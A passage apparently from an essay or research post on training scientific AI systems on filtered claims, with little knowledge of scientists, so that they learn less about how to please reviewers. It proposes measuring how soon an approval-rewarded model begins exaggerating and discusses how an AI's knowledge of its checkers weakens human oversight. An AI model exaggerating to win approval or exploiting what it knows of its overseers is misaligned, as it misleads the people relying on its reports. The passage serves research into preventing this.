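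A direct test should therefore measure both how well a model predicts reviewers' preferences and how soon it learns to exaggerate. Researchers could train two models of the same size, one on papers and one on claims, and ask each to predict which of two equally sound proposals reviewers would prefer. They could then reward both models for approval and count the rounds before each begins to exaggerate. If the claims-trained model knew less at the start but exaggerated just as soon, the filtering would have added very little safety.

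### How much should it know about scientists?

Incomplete filtering could still help, because the danger probably comes in degrees. According to Kumar and Garrabrant, human checks are more informative when the AI knows less about the people doing the checking. An AI that has to learn about its users from their messages starts at a disadvantage, and its developers can limit or inspect those messages. A partial filter does harm mainly if people trust it too much and check the AI's proposals less carefully.

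The argument against such training is that an AI has to know something about scientists to judge what they report. This is true even in chemistry, where an AI that knows nothing about working hours may assume that a material needs to be heated overnight because of its properties. In medicine, an AI that knows nothing about sponsors or careers would take two positive trials at face value.

A fairly crude model of scientists might be enough. The AI could learn how often larger trials confirm each kind of team's claims and discount new claims accordingly, without knowing what the teams want. These rates go out of date when behaviour changes, for example after a new registration law, and the AI wouldn't notice until it had more results. Developers could also do the discounting themselves and train the AI only on pooled, corrected estimates. The AI would then need to know even less about scientists,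 but it couldn't tell when the developers had got the correction wrong.

I think training on neutral claims is most attractive where experiments are cheap. A robotic laboratory can test a shorter heating time, so an AI that misreads chemists' habits will soon discover its mistake. An AI that recommends treatments can't run a new trial whenever it doubts an old one, so it would lose much more by not understanding why people publish what they do.
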